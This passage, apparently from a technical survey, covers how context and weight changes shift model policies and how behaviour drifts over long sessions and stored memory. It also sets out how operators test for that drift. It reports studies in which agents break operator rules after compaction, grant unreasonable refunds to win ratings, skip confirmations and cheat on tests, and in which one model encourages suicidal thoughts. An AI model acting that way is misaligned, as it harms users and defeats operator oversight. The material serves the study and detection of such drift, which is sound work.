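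The effects of both routes also depended on the task and the prompt. The opening that helped Qwen3-14B with mathematics lowered its score on a coding test from 86.3% to 82.6%. A larger Olmo model, trained by reinforcement learning with one prompt format, scored 89.7% in that format but 54.3% in another. Adding a suitable opening in the second format raised its score to 92.4%. A team that retrains a model therefore still has to test it in the contexts where it will run.

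### Moving a prompt into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a context as it did with one. *Prompt Baking*, by Bhargava and colleagues, uses this method. The original model answers a set of questions with the prompt in place, and a copy without the prompt learns to match the original's probabilities at every token of those answers. Training changed only a small set of added weights and sometimes took just five minutes.

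After the team baked worked examples for six benchmarks into the weights, the baked copies scored within 1.4 percentage points, without a prompt, of the original model with the examples in its context. Facts transferred less completely. On questions about a news event, the original model scored 5% with no report in its context, 65% with one and 80% with two. The baked copies scored 55% with one report baked in and 77.5% with both.

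If the refund shop trained the model to reproduce the exact effect of its twenty generous decisions, the retrained model would approve half of the borderline requests given only the one-line instruction. Its policy would then be 0.51 nats from the base policy, as far as the frozen model's policy with the decisions in its context. Changing the weights and changing the context can produce the same policy, so knowing which one a team changed does not tell us how far the result is from the base model.

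The two models would still respond differently to later changes. Bhargava and colleagues found that giving a baked model its old prompt often strengthened the behaviour, so an operator who bakes in a prompt and forgets to delete it may get a larger shift than intended. Stopping the training early gave a weaker version of the behaviour, which ordinary prompts do not allow. In preliminary tests, however, partly baked facts sometimes led models to invent related information, and some models brought up recently baked news without being asked.

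The self-distillation method of Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trains a copy of the model on answers the copy writes itself, with the model, given a demonstration in its context, acting as the teacher. The copy learned three skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones, whereas supervised fine-tuning on each new skill damaged the others. In a test of facts about natural disasters in 2025, the self-distilled model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% for supervised fine-tuning and 91% for the original model with the right article in its context.

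The copy can also learn behaviors that make sense only with the context present. For example, it sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training largely removed this.

Trainers can limit each correction the teacher makes in such a process. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) caps it at 0.1 nats, which in one case let the probability of a useful step rise from 5% to 17%. The cap does not limit the total distance from the original model, because the teacher's weights follow the student's during training.

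### Combining the two in Fast-Slow Training

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning on the weights with GEPA on the prompts. The paper calls the weights "slow" and the prompts "fast", because prompts can change quickly and separately for each task. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B on physics, predicting the output of Python functions (CodeIO) and checking claims against Wikipedia (HoVer-hard). A fourth set of experiments, on mathematics, used the team's own fine-tuned version of the model.

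Fast-Slow Training (FST) alternates between improving prompts and updating weights. GEPA first improves the prompts for the model's current weights, using edits proposed by GPT-5.2. It keeps four or eight prompts that do well on different problems. The model then attempts each training problem eight times, with the attempts divided equally among the prompts, and the weights are updated to favour the attempts that scored higher within each group of eight. After six weight updates, GEPA revises the prompts again. In the main experiments, neither FST nor the reinforcement learning baseline used a KL penalty.

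FST matched the best score from reinforcement learning alone with a third of the training steps on CodeIO and HoVer-hard, and with about 1.4 times fewer on mathematics. GEPA's own trials added 18% to 48% more model runs per step, but the total needed to match that score was still lower. FST also reached higher final scores:

| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with its original prompt | 22.8% | 2.6% |
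| Base model with an evolved prompt | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| Prompt evolved once, then reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| FST | 43.7% | 22.9% |

Evolving a prompt once before training added almost nothing to the final score, so the advantage came from revising the prompts as the weights changed.

### What the lower KL divergence measures

At the same reward, FST models were up to 70% closer to the base model in KL divergence than models trained by reinforcement learning alone. In a test on the larger Qwen3-32B, they were 78% closer. The two methods showed no difference on mathematics, which the team attributes to the custom base model being weaker at following instructions.

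The team probably measured these figures without the evolved prompts. For an additional task, answering medical questions, it removed those prompts before measuring the KL divergence so that the number would reflect "only how far the slow weights have moved". The main experiments used the same estimator, and the paper also describes the divergence there as a measure of movement in the weights. However, the main text specifies only that the inputs were held-out validation prompts.

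The reward, by contrast, came from FST models with their evolved prompts in place. The comparison therefore includes the prompt's effect on performance but not its effect on distance from the base model. By this measure, a frozen model would have zero divergence however much its prompt changed its behaviour.

On CodeIO, the evolved prompt raised the FST weights' score from 25.1% to 43.1% at one point in training, while the weights from reinforcement learning alone scored 38.1% without an evolved prompt. Adding the prompt moved the FST model by at least 0.08 nats per answer, and possibly far more. The FST weights stayed closer to the base partly because they had learned less of the task.

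The evolved prompts could also change behaviour that the scores do not measure. The CodeIO prompt grew from four sentences to about a page and included a warning not to answer "cannot compute". The warning is sensible for a test in which every problem has an answer, but on other tasks it could discourage a model from admitting that it does not know. A KL measurement taken after removing the prompt would not detect this effect.

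Even the smaller movement of the weights can add up to a large one over a whole answer. On the medical questions, one model moved 0.059 nats per token with FST and 0.071 with reinforcement learning alone, or about 30 and 36 nats over a 500-token answer.

### Learning a second task

FST has a clearer advantage when the model has to learn a new task afterwards. Tiwari and colleagues trained models on mathematics or physics, using either FST or reinforcement learning alone, then used ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them HoVer-hard. After mathematics, the model trained by reinforcement learning alone fell to about 0% on the new task within 40 steps and never recovered, while the FST model learned it almost as well as the base model did. After physics, the gap was smaller, with the FST model scoring 24.2% and the other model 19.9%.

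Distance from the base probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because the gap was largest after mathematics, where FST had shown no KL advantage. In a separate experiment, the team trained one model on HoVer, CodeIO and physics in sequence. The final CodeIO score was 20.4% with ordinary reinforcement learning, 20.2% with a KL penalty and 40.6% with FST. With a prompt evolved only once, at the start of each task, the score was 34.2%. The KL penalty was weak (coefficient 0.001), so a stronger one might have had a different effect.

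There is less evidence that FST reduces forgetting. Every method in that sequence kept a HoVer score of 44% to 46%. FST and reinforcement learning alone also performed about equally well on tests outside the training task, which used no evolved prompts.

Changing both the context and the weights makes it harder to undo or replace just one of them. On HoVer-hard, the FST weights scored 21.2% with the prompt evolved alongside them, but 17.9% with a prompt evolved for the base model. Deleting the evolved prompt does not restore the base policy, because the weights have changed too.

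### Comparing the routes

An operator may have little reason to retrain a model for a new format or for facts that already fit in the context. Training becomes more attractive when the base model rarely succeeds and no prompt helps enough. In either case, the operator should test the complete system with the prompts it will use.

| | Changing the context | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Removing everything added restores the base policy | Requires a saved copy of the old weights |
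| Effect on unrelated inputs | None if the new text is absent, but possible on every request that includes it | Possible on every request; baking in examples cost at most 3.4 points on other benchmarks |
| Ceiling on performance | 10.1% on HoVer-hard with an evolved prompt, but a two-token opening matched reinforcement learning on Olmo-3-7B | 19.7% on HoVer-hard with reinforcement learning, or 22.9% when combined with evolving prompts |
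| Measured distance: tool calls | 0.68 nats with a demonstration | 1.26 nats after supervised fine-tuning |
| Measured distance: Olmo's opening only | At least 1.97 nats when forced | 0.68 nats after reinforcement learning |
| Visibility of the change | People can read the new text but may not foresee its effects | People cannot read the change in the weights and have to compare outputs |

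## Tracking drift over long sessions and stored memory

Testing a system with its starting prompts covers only its early behaviour. A coding agent may later take thousands of steps, and a customer-service agent may keep notes for months, so the context keeps changing after the test. Behavioural drift is a change in behaviour that grows or persists as context accumulates. It can happen within a session, as the conversation gets longer, and between sessions, as software summarises old conversations and stores lessons from them.

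### Ten turns with another model as the reference

Many researchers expect drift to grow with every turn. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that it levelled off. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-7B on two tasks. In one, the model rewrote a passage over eight turns as exactly three formal bullet points, while the user kept asking for things that conflicted with those rules, such as a personal anecdote. In the other, the models played customers with a fixed goal in simulated retail and airline conversations of about ten turns. At each turn t, the team computed

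Dₜ = KL(tested model ‖ GPT-4.1),

which compares the token probabilities of the two models after the same conversation so far.

They describe the change from one turn to the next with a recurrence:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ.

Here g is the systematic change at the current level of divergence, η is random variation of limited size, and δ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder of the goal. If g is positive when the divergence is low and negative when it is high, the divergence moves towards a level D* at which the expected change is zero.

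Suppose D* is 10 and each turn closes half the remaining gap. A divergence that starts at 2 then rises to 6, 8 and 9. If a reminder subtracts 1 on every turn, the long-run level falls from 10 to 8. A single reminder also subtracts 1, but its effect halves on each later turn. In this model, an occasional reminder lowers the divergence for a while but doesn't change the long-run level.

The team also derives a bound,

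|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ |D₀ − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ),

where λ is the share of the gap that remains after each turn, ε is the largest random change, and δ̄ is the average effect of the corrections. Without corrections, the divergence ends up within ε/(1 − λ) of D*. If the corrections are stronger than the noise, however, the right-hand side eventually becomes negative, which no distance can be. The bound therefore supports the idea of settling but not the claimed effect of reminders. The team presents the recurrence as a way to interpret its results and does not claim that it describes all models.

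In the customer simulations, reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%. It fell from 5.83 to 5.39 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 6.82 to 6.38 for Qwen2-7B, and from 6.88 to 6.07 for Llama-3.1-70B. Another model rated how well the simulated customers kept to their profile and goal, and its scores rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

### Weak points in the fitted levels

Dongre and colleagues estimated D* by fitting a straight line, change = a + bD, and finding the value of D at which the change is zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, D* was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them. For Llama-3.1-70B, it rose from 14.8 without reminders to 15.7 with them, although the paper describes a consistent fall.

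An eight-turn conversation has only seven turn-to-turn changes, which is very little data for fitting a line. The slope b is also hard to interpret. If the divergence only fluctuated at random around a fixed average, a lower value would tend to follow an unusually high one, and the slope would be about −1. The slopes for Llama-3.1-70B were −1.05 and −1.01, so there is no need to assume a force that pulls the model back.

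With reminders, the slope for Llama-3.1-8B was −2.44. Taken literally, this means that a divergence 1 above the level of 17.6 would fall to 1.4 below it on the next turn and rise to 2.1 above it on the turn after. The swings would keep growing, so the divergence would never settle at that level.

The paper also gives conflicting figures for how far GPT-4.1 diverges from itself: under 0.05 in the text, about 0.7 in a plot, and 1.8 in the fitted results without reminders. A model's divergence from itself on identical text is exactly zero, so these figures must come from estimation error or from differences in what the two copies read. If the method can be wrong by 1.8, a fall from 20.4 to 17.6 is not much larger than the error.

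The plain averages are better evidence. They show no runaway growth in divergence over eight to ten turns and a modest benefit from reminders. But they measure the distance to GPT-4.1, and that distance can stay the same while both models move. For example, GPT-4.1 might approve 20% of borderline refunds at the start of a conversation and 60% at the end, while a smaller model goes from 10% to 46%. The divergence between them is 0.04 nats both times, but the smaller model has moved 0.43 nats from its own starting policy.

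### Comparing a model with itself

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared each model's stated positions before and after an activity that filled its context. They also tested the models' actions by offering them choices or tools that implied a position. For example, booking a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism.

For ten rounds, some models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model, or the other model tried to persuade them. Others read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched political subjects on the web. The table gives the percentage of positions and actions that changed. The persuasion figures are for arguments based on facts.

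| Activity | GPT-5, positions | GPT-5, actions | Claude 4 Sonnet, positions | Claude 4 Sonnet, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7 | 40.6 | 24.9 | 40.0 |
| Persuasion | 72.7 | 43.3 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| Reading | 13.5 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| Web research | 1.7 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 14.9 |

Some of the models' positions changed after they read or did research, even though nobody was trying to persuade them. Grok 4 changed the most after reading, shifting its stated position on 27.2% of political questions. Stated positions generally moved towards the politics of the text. The models leaned progressive to begin with, so conservative texts could shift them further.

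These percentages don't measure how far a model's policy moved. An undecided model may give two different answers by chance, even if its policy has not changed, and the team chose safety questions on which models disagreed. The main comparison is also between an empty context and a full one, so it cannot separate the effect of content from that of length. Still, chance alone would not explain why positions moved in the direction of the text.

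Over two to ten rounds of persuasion, most changes in the model's stated positions came early, while changes in its actions kept growing. An operator who only asked the model for its views could therefore conclude that drift had stopped while its choice of tools was still changing.

With conservative texts, positions changed more as the reading grew from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, whereas with progressive texts a change usually came early or not at all. To find which sentences were responsible, Geng and colleagues tested Grok 4 on a selection of questions and conservative texts. It changed its position 90% of the time, and still did so at least 83% of the time after they blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question. They conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than specific information in it. But the ten most relevant sentences alone also changed 77% of Grok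 4's positions, so either the framing or a few relevant sentences seem to be enough. Deleting risky-looking passages may therefore not undo the drift.

### Real coding sessions

Coding agents often run for much longer than ten rounds. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 long sessions from 29 volunteers. Most of the sessions were software work, and each had between 28 and 2,484 user messages. At chosen points, the team copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question, and discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. The team also asked the same model the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length and structure. The base policy is the model's behavior after this filler.

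The main questions were about the model itself, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A model typically replied that it had no personal preferences after filler, but after hours of coding it might choose Python and praise its quick feedback. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 meant that it fully kept the usual assistant manner.

The researchers tested 23 models on one session of 1,242 user messages and 9,643 agent steps. In 17 of them, the real session lowered the score by at least 0.30 compared with filler. The drop was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Opus 4.1's score barely changed. Neither the developer nor the use of extended reasoning predicted which models would drift. A Claude model had produced the session, so models from other developers may partly have been imitating Claude.

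The drift began early. At the first step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.68 lower than it did after filler, and the gap was still between 0.6 and 0.9 after 1,500 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap at step 5 but a gap of 0.68 at step 25. Across all 57 sessions, which the team tested with Claude Sonnet 5, the gap shrank slightly from the first third of a session to the last. In most of these tests, the model received only about 30,000 characters at a time, which could have hidden a gradual build-up, but the gap did not grow in tests with the full text either.

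Compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary, did not reset the drift. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, too little to matter by the team's standard. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had nearly the same effect as the real one, so the particular history did not matter much. The general style of a working session seems to cause the shift, and a summary can preserve that style.

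The size of the effect is less certain than its timing. For Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge found an average gap of 0.17, but five judge models disagreed even about its direction, and their combined estimate was 0.04. The gap also varies widely among newer models, from 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

A change of manner can cause practical problems. When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a single command with no introduction, its output was 13.8 times as long late in the real session as it was after filler. This did not happen when the request specified the exact output, such as a fixed piece of JSON (a standard data format). Simple factual questions were also unaffected in nearly every model. For tool calls that continued the same task, the real session helped, because it contained the file names and errors the model needed.

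### Whether a reminder brings back the original policy

Ding and colleagues changed the model's manner with one exchange of about 78 tokens, which they call an anchor. They tell the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, then show it one example of a bare command. In ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the average score was 1.54 without the anchor and 2.91 with it. The anchor's effect lasted at least 100 more messages, whereas the effect of reminding the model of the session's original goal faded.

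Exchanges in the same format on irrelevant subjects, such as converting kilometres to metres, raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16. Part of the anchor's benefit therefore came from interrupting the session with a tidy exchange, whatever its subject. Stating the anchor's instructions twice, without the example, raised the score to 2.99, slightly better than the anchor itself.

The anchor seems to push the models past their original manner, although the team says it restores that manner. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.47 after filler (the baseline), 0.83 after the real session and 3.00 with the anchor, so the session left it 0.64 points below the baseline and the anchor put it 1.53 points above. For Claude Opus 4.1, which had not drifted, the anchor raised the score from 0.93 to 2.77. The anchor is a new instruction to disclaim preferences, and an operator may want the resulting policy, which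 fits the judge's standard for an assistant better than the base policy did.

### Persona drift in the model's internal activity

Persona drift is researchers' term for a model's gradual departure from the assistant role that developers trained it to play. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself.

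*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for the drift in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers had three open models play up to 275 characters, such as a ghost or a consultant, and averaged the activations. They then subtracted this average from the average for the model's normal answers to get a direction, the "assistant axis". A model's position along this axis indicates how much the model is behaving like its usual assistant.

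They then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other language models playing the users. All three models stayed close to the assistant's usual range when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

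The latest user message strongly predicted a model's position on the axis (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but hardly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous answer (R² of 0.10). This suggests that the models responded mainly to what the user had just written, and that returning to practical questions might bring them back. But earlier turns still matter because they influence what the user writes.

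A model can move away from the assistant's end of the axis without giving harmful answers. After a model had played a role, its position was only moderately correlated with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn (between 0.39 and 0.52). The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role produced more harmful answers. Keeping the activations above a minimum on the axis cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering benchmark scores. Operators cannot do this through the context or most commercial interfaces because it changes the model's computation directly.

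A model's internal position can also change without a matching change in its visible manner. When Ding and colleagues pushed the activations of Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant's end at one layer, the judged manner of its answers did not recover.

### Why the findings differ

The four main studies of drift within a session use different references and measure different things.

| Study | Longest run | Reference | Measure | Pattern |
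|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dongre and colleagues | About 10 turns | GPT-4.1 | KL divergence | Roughly level |
| Geng and colleagues | 10 rounds, or 80,000 words | Same model before the activity | Positions and actions | Positions change early, actions keep changing |
| Ding and colleagues | 2,484 user messages | Same model after filler | Manner of answering | Early change that persists |
| Lu and colleagues | 15 turns | Same model's usual assistant role | Activations | Depends on the subject and the latest message |

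Their results mostly fit together. A policy can change quickly at the start of a session and then stop changing, so a plot of its divergence over time looks flat. Theories of in-context learning as Bayesian inference also predict this, since further evidence adds little once the model is confident about the kind of text it is reading. A flat line shows that drift has stopped growing, but the model may have settled far from its base policy.

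The actions in the study by Geng and colleagues are the main exception, because they kept changing for as long as the persuasion lasted. None of the four studies reports the KL divergence of a model's current policy from its starting policy over a long session, although that measurement would test the claim about frozen models most directly.

### How summaries turn hints into facts

When a conversation ends or no longer fits in the context, software selects what to keep, usually by having a language model write a summary or a list of memories. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) reproduces a prompt modelled on one memory product. The prompt requires each memory to be "one concise English declarative sentence" and forbids any note of where the information came from. This format leaves little room to record doubt or the circumstances in which somebody said something.

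Suppose a customer of the refund shop says that store credit would be slightly better than cash this time. The first summary might record that the customer prefers store credit. At the next refund, the agent gives store credit without asking, and the customer accepts it. Based on these two refunds, a later summary may record that the customer always wants store credit, even though the agent made the choice the second time.

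Repeated rewriting makes such a change likely even if each step is fairly careful. If each summary has a 20% chance of dropping the word "slightly", the word survives five summaries only about a third of the time. Later summaries can't restore it unless the model writing them can see the original conversation, so the errors tend to go in one direction.

*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) measured a similar effect for events. As a model repeatedly extracted and merged its memories, its record of when an event happened, and of whether the event was planned, uncertain or real, changed more and more. In one example, a woman's plan to found an academy became a statement that she was already building it. The study also gave three models either a correct memory or a distorted one, with everything else the same. The distorted memory raised their failure rates by 84 to 93 percentage points. The models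 relied almost completely on the stored text, so a small error in a summary could determine the answer.

### How compaction drops rules

A summary can also leave out a rule altogether. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests this by giving an agent a rule in an early message, such as never to send email outside the company. After a long stretch of routine work, the software replaces the history with a summary, and the user asks for something that would break the rule. A program checks whether the agent's tool call breaks the rule, so the result does not depend on a judge model.

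Chen tested seven models on nine rules. With the full history in the context, the agents never broke a rule in 189 runs. After one compaction, they broke one in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and zero for GLM-5.1. With no violations in 189 runs, the true rate with the full history could be at most about 1.6% at 95% confidence. Even from 1.6%, a rise to 30% means a shift of at least 0.64 nats, which is more than in the refund shop.

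When the agents were given no rule, they took the otherwise forbidden action in 47% of runs. Compaction therefore moved them away from the operator's policy and towards how they would have behaved without the rule. A measurement against the empty prompt could show the system moving closer to its base model while it was becoming less safe.

The loss of the rule explains most of the change. Chen had three other models check 81 of the summaries for the rule. The agents never broke the rule in the 18 cases where a majority of the models found it in the summary, but they broke it in 40% of the 63 cases where a majority found it missing. Length alone does not explain the violations, since GLM-5.1 also obeyed the rule in a long, uncompacted history. It broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and never when Chen added the rule back to the same summary.

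GLM-5.1's good result came from the summaries it wrote. When DeepSeek wrote the summary instead, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 53% of runs on the company-policy tasks. An operator can therefore change how the whole system behaves by changing only the summarising model.

Compaction mainly affected rules that exist only in the context. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against actions that models often refuse because of their training, such as revealing a customer's social security number. General safety tests concentrate on the second kind of rule, so they could miss most of the increase in violations.

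As the limit on the summary fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. In a test of repeated compaction, violations rose to 78% after four rounds. Rules in the system prompt were safe because the software did not summarise it, but the same rules were not safe in a user message, a stored memory or a tool's output. Copying the rule back word for word after each compaction kept violations at zero.

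Chen deliberately used short summaries, and every run ended with a request to break the rule, so agents in ordinary use will break rules less often than 30% of the time. But with a summarising component from LangMem, an existing memory library for agents, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM-5.1 in 70%.

These results are compatible with Ding and colleagues' finding that compaction barely changed a model's manner. A model's style is present throughout a session, so a summary can easily keep it, whereas a rule may appear in a single sentence unrelated to the current task. Compaction can therefore preserve an unwanted drift in manner while deleting the instruction that was preventing an unwanted act.

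### How stored successes become bad habits

Accurate memories can also cause drift if an agent draws the wrong lesson from them. Shao and colleagues, whose coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests after three rounds of learning, also followed a customer-service agent over 100 simulated rounds. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and stored its actions with the ratings it received. Every ten rounds, they tested it on ten requests.

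The agent's behaviour stayed stable for 50 rounds but had collapsed by round 60. In between, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The researchers tracked only this scenario, with ten requests, so the exact timing means little. But the case shows how one memory can change a policy abruptly, and a check at round 50 would have given no warning. When the same researchers retrained models on their own outputs, safety declined gradually.

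In the 40 handwritten cases, none of the seven models acted unsafely without the stored history, but with it they did so in 71.8% of cases on average. One medical agent, whose history showed reassurance working well with patients, suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Instructing the models to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced the average to 51.4%. A similar instruction raised the coding agent's refusal rate to 66.9%, reversing just over a quarter of the drop.

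This can happen even when no one rewards bad conduct. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes agents that overgeneralise from reasonable requests. A request to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up carried over to high-stakes tasks, and a request for kindness led agents to approve incorrect work. Each request was harmless in its original setting, but the memory did not preserve the limits of that setting. More capable Claude models had the same problem, and with memory they cheated more than weaker models on a test that gives agents a chance to cheat. The study covers mostly one model family and fairly short tasks.

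### When lessons accumulate

*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tested each lesson on its own by comparing an agent with and without it. Many lessons helped on tasks similar to the one they came from but hurt performance on tasks just outside their scope. Broad lessons did more damage than specific ones. When the agent added lessons one after another, errors accumulated, even though each lesson had improved the result on its original task. A developer who tests lessons only on the tasks that produced them will therefore tend to keep harmful ones.

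Task order also matters. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) repeated two established memory methods several times and shuffled the tasks. The results varied widely between runs. Learning made the agent worse when the tasks came in random order or when the agent was already strong. Two copies of a system with the same frozen model and prompts could therefore end up with different policies if they received the same tasks in a different order.

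Some of this accumulation depends on how the memory works. *More Memory, Worse Agents* proposes keeping the records of past attempts but writing new guidance for each task and discarding it afterwards. Faulty guidance then cannot carry over into later guidance, but a faulty record can still mislead the agent each time it writes new guidance.

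## Testing an adapted system and limiting its drift

An operator can detect drift by running a fixed set of tests before a system starts to adapt and repeating them as its context changes. The tests should cover the whole system, because new lessons, summaries or steps can change its behaviour even if the model stays the same.

### Recording the baseline

The operator first records everything that affects the system's answers: the exact model version, all prompts and stored lessons, the tools, the order of calls and the sampling settings. The record should also include the baseline's answers to the tests. The judge model in *Enmo Safety* at first counted summaries as obeying an instruction hidden in a document when they only mentioned it. After the team corrected this error, new scores could not be compared with earlier ones. An operator who has kept the original answers can rescore them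 with a corrected judge.

A commercial provider may also change the weights of a model that the operator assumes is frozen. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) cites a study by Ma and colleagues in which 10.9% of individual predictions got worse after updates to hosted models. Rerunning the original prompts alongside the new ones shows whether the model itself has changed.

### Building the probe set

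A probe set is a fixed set of inputs that the operator runs before and after each change. The refund shop's on-task probes would include clear and borderline refund requests, and its off-task probes might include delivery questions and requests to draft an email. Its safety probes would include fraudulent claims, requests for another customer's address and chances to pay without approval. The operator should run some probes after a long, realistic conversation or a compaction, since a fresh session may not show drift or a lost rule.

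The on-task probes also need cases that look different from the practice tasks. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that learned to trade in simulated markets while their models stayed fixed. When the new cases resembled the practice ones, two of the learning methods, SkillOpt and SkillGrad, did better than an agent that learned nothing. Both did worse than that agent when the market data appeared in a different form or the opponents changed.

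The program that rewrites the prompts (the optimiser) must not have access to the probes. In a check by Mitra and Mahmud, accuracy was 95.3% when the optimiser had access to the test examples and 73.4% when it did not. Using examples only to guide and choose between prompts also inflates the scores on those examples. Across 17 optimised prompts, the average gain was 7.9 percentage points on examples used this way and 5.2 points on unused ones. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) therefore bars its optimiser from altering the evaluation sets or copying real test cases into a prompt.

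### Measuring ordinary variation

Before testing any change, the operator runs the unchanged baseline several times to see how much its results vary by chance. When Lin and colleagues repeated cases in the trading tests, even the agent that learned nothing scored lower on 23.6% of them. Without that control, drops of this kind would have looked like forgetting.

How far scores fall matters as well as how often. SkillOpt's scores fell in only 20.8% of cases, but its average loss was 1.45 points on the benchmark's scale, compared with 0.93 for the agent that learned nothing. In the worst tenth of cases, SkillOpt lost an average of 12.7 points and the other agent lost 7.5. Because a few learning runs can account for most of the loss, an operator with enough resources should repeat the whole learning process with the tasks in different orders.

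### Testing each change

The operator then tests every change to a prompt, a library or the arrangement of agents, preferably one at a time. Each test should count how many probes improved and how many got worse, because gains and losses can cancel out in the total. Mitra and Mahmud optimised a prompt for deciding whether courtroom statements are hearsay. GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 35 correct answers out of 49 to 36, but seven answers had become right and six had become wrong. GPT-4o-mini had a net loss of one correct answer, but 17 answers had changed. Some of these changes may be chance variation, which is another reason to measure that variation before testing a change.

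Both versions have to answer the same probes. The software behind *Enmo Safety* once rejected an update because the updated version was missing an answer, which made its one unsafe answer out of 89 look worse than the earlier version's one out of 90. The team then restricted the comparison to probes that both versions had answered.

### Comparing with the start as well as the last version

Small losses can add up even if every update passes its test. In an invented example, an agent refuses 380 of 400 dangerous requests, or 95%. Its operator accepts ten updates, each of which costs two refusals, or half a percentage point. For two versions with refusal rates p₁ and p₂ on n probes each, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the change is

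(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

| Comparison | Refusals out of 400 | Change (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and update 1 | 380 and 378 | −0.5 | −3.6 to +2.6 |
| Updates 4 and 5 | 372 and 370 | −0.5 | −4.1 to +3.1 |
| Updates 9 and 10 | 362 and 360 | −0.5 | −4.6 to +3.6 |
| Start and update 5 | 380 and 370 | −2.5 | −5.9 to +0.9 |
| Start and update 10 | 380 and 360 | −5.0 | −8.6 to −1.4 |

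The interval for every step includes zero, so the operator never detects a loss by comparing each version with the previous one. The operator would need about 31,000 probes per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point fall. Comparing the current version with the original reveals the loss after ten updates, but by then the agent answers twice as many dangerous requests as it did at first.

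The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, but the operator can get a more precise result by comparing the answers probe by probe. Suppose that, between the start and the tenth update, 28 requests went from refused to answered and eight went the other way. By McNemar's test, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in a thousand times. The interval narrows to between −7.9 and −2.1 points. For a single update that loses eight refusals and gains six, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 79% of the time.

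Comparing the system with its starting version after each of ten updates creates ten chances of a false alarm. A simple correction is to divide the usual 5% significance threshold by ten, to 0.5%. The probe-by-probe comparison, with a p-value of 0.1%, is still significant at that threshold, but the comparison in the table, at 0.7%, is not.

A rule that tolerates small losses has the same weakness if it compares each update only with the last version. *Enmo Safety* lets refusals of harmless requests rise by up to two points in one update if unsafe behaviour falls. Ten such updates could raise refusals by 20 points. The operator can prevent this by also limiting the total change from the starting version, for example to two points for the refusal rate on dangerous requests.

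### Finding the cause and going back

When a test finds a change, the operator reruns the probes with the new context removed. Lin and colleagues did this by switching off what an agent had learned and testing the agent on the same cases. The score fell by 1.24 points for SkillBoost, the method with the largest gains, so the learned text accounted for much of the improvement.

If removing the lessons in the invented example brings refusals back to about 380, the lessons caused the loss. If it does not, the operator should check for a changed tool, an old summary still in the context, or a model update. To find one harmful lesson among 40, the operator can remove half of the remaining candidates in each round of testing, which takes at most six rounds. This search can fail if several lessons cause the harm together.

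Returning to an earlier version requires a saved copy of each one. *Simplicity is Enough* has its optimiser save each prompt before applying it, and *Enmo Safety* also logs the reason and test results for each update. An experience library needs the same saved versions and logs, along with the original records its lessons came from.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping those records in a log that nobody can edit and regularly correcting the memory against it. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T updates could reach T × ε. Correcting the memory every N updates limits the total to about N × ε, plus any error the correction leaves behind. With 1,000 updates and a correction every 20, the limit is about 50 times lower.

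This result assumes that the correction works, and Lam and colleagues have not tested the design. The result also concerns how closely the stored text matches the record, not how the agent behaves. The researchers expect the checks to slow the agent down, and a strict check for contradictions might reject a real change, such as a customer's new address.

### Accepting changes only after validation

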